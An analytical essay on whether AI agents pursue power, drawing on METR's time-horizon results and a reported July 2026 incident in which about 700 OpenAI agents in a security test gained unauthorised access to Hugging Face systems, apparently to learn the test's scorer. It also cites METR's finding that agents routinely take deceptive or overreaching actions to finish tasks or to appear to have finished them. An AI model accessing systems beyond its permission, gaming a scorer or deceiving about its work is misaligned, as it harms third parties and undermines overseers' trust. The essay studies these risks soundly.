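A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long it can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another. METR's longer tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Success on these tasks is therefore some evidence that a model has the persistence long projects require.

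The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They mainly involve software, machine learning and computer security, they come with clear instructions, and a program can check the result. METR found that models do worse on messier work. A campaign for power would be extremely messy, because rivals would react and no program could check whether the campaign had succeeded.

METR's results also suggest why models fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. So GPT-5 seems to have failed mostly because it couldn't do particular tasks, and less often because of random lapses. That weakens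 the hope that such lapses will stop AI systems from carrying out long plans, though a model that fails a task six times might fail in a different way each time.

None of this is evidence of a lasting goal. A builder can work persistently on a stranger's house for two years, then hand over the keys and do something else. According to a review by METR (2026), Anthropic said it had found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Claude Opus 4.6, and that the model had limits in carrying out complex long-term plans. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the claim about planning will be hard to repeat for later models if time horizons keep growing.

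### An aim that ends with the test

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test helped gain unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Access to another company's computers is power over resources. The agents apparently wanted it as a means to a good score, so this looks like power-seeking from a near-term aim. Even if they wanted only information, they had to take some control to get it, just as a student who breaks into a teacher's office to read the marking scheme has to take control of the office for a while. The teacher has reason to object whatever the student wanted it for.

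Her motive matters more for predicting what she will do next. Once she has read the scheme, she has no reason to stay, just as LeCun's coffee robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. If METR is right about the agents' motive, their reason for wanting access would have disappeared when the test ended. However, METR's conclusion is a judgement, and its investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to get through the enormous records. The Decoder had earlier reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, which would also have been a near-term aim.

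The incident resembles behaviour that METR (2026) had described in a progress report that June. METR said that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions "to gain long-term power" outside artificial scenarios. Such behaviour may come to serve longer-term aims as companies give agents longer tasks. An agent that has a year to make a business profitable could have a use for money, access and influence throughout that year.

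The hundreds of agents that worked together in July did not need to be parts of a unified planner to do so. They were separate copies of several models, and many had the same reason to act because they faced the same kind of test. METR's explanation does not require them to have shared a lasting aim like that of the fictional Agent-4's copies.
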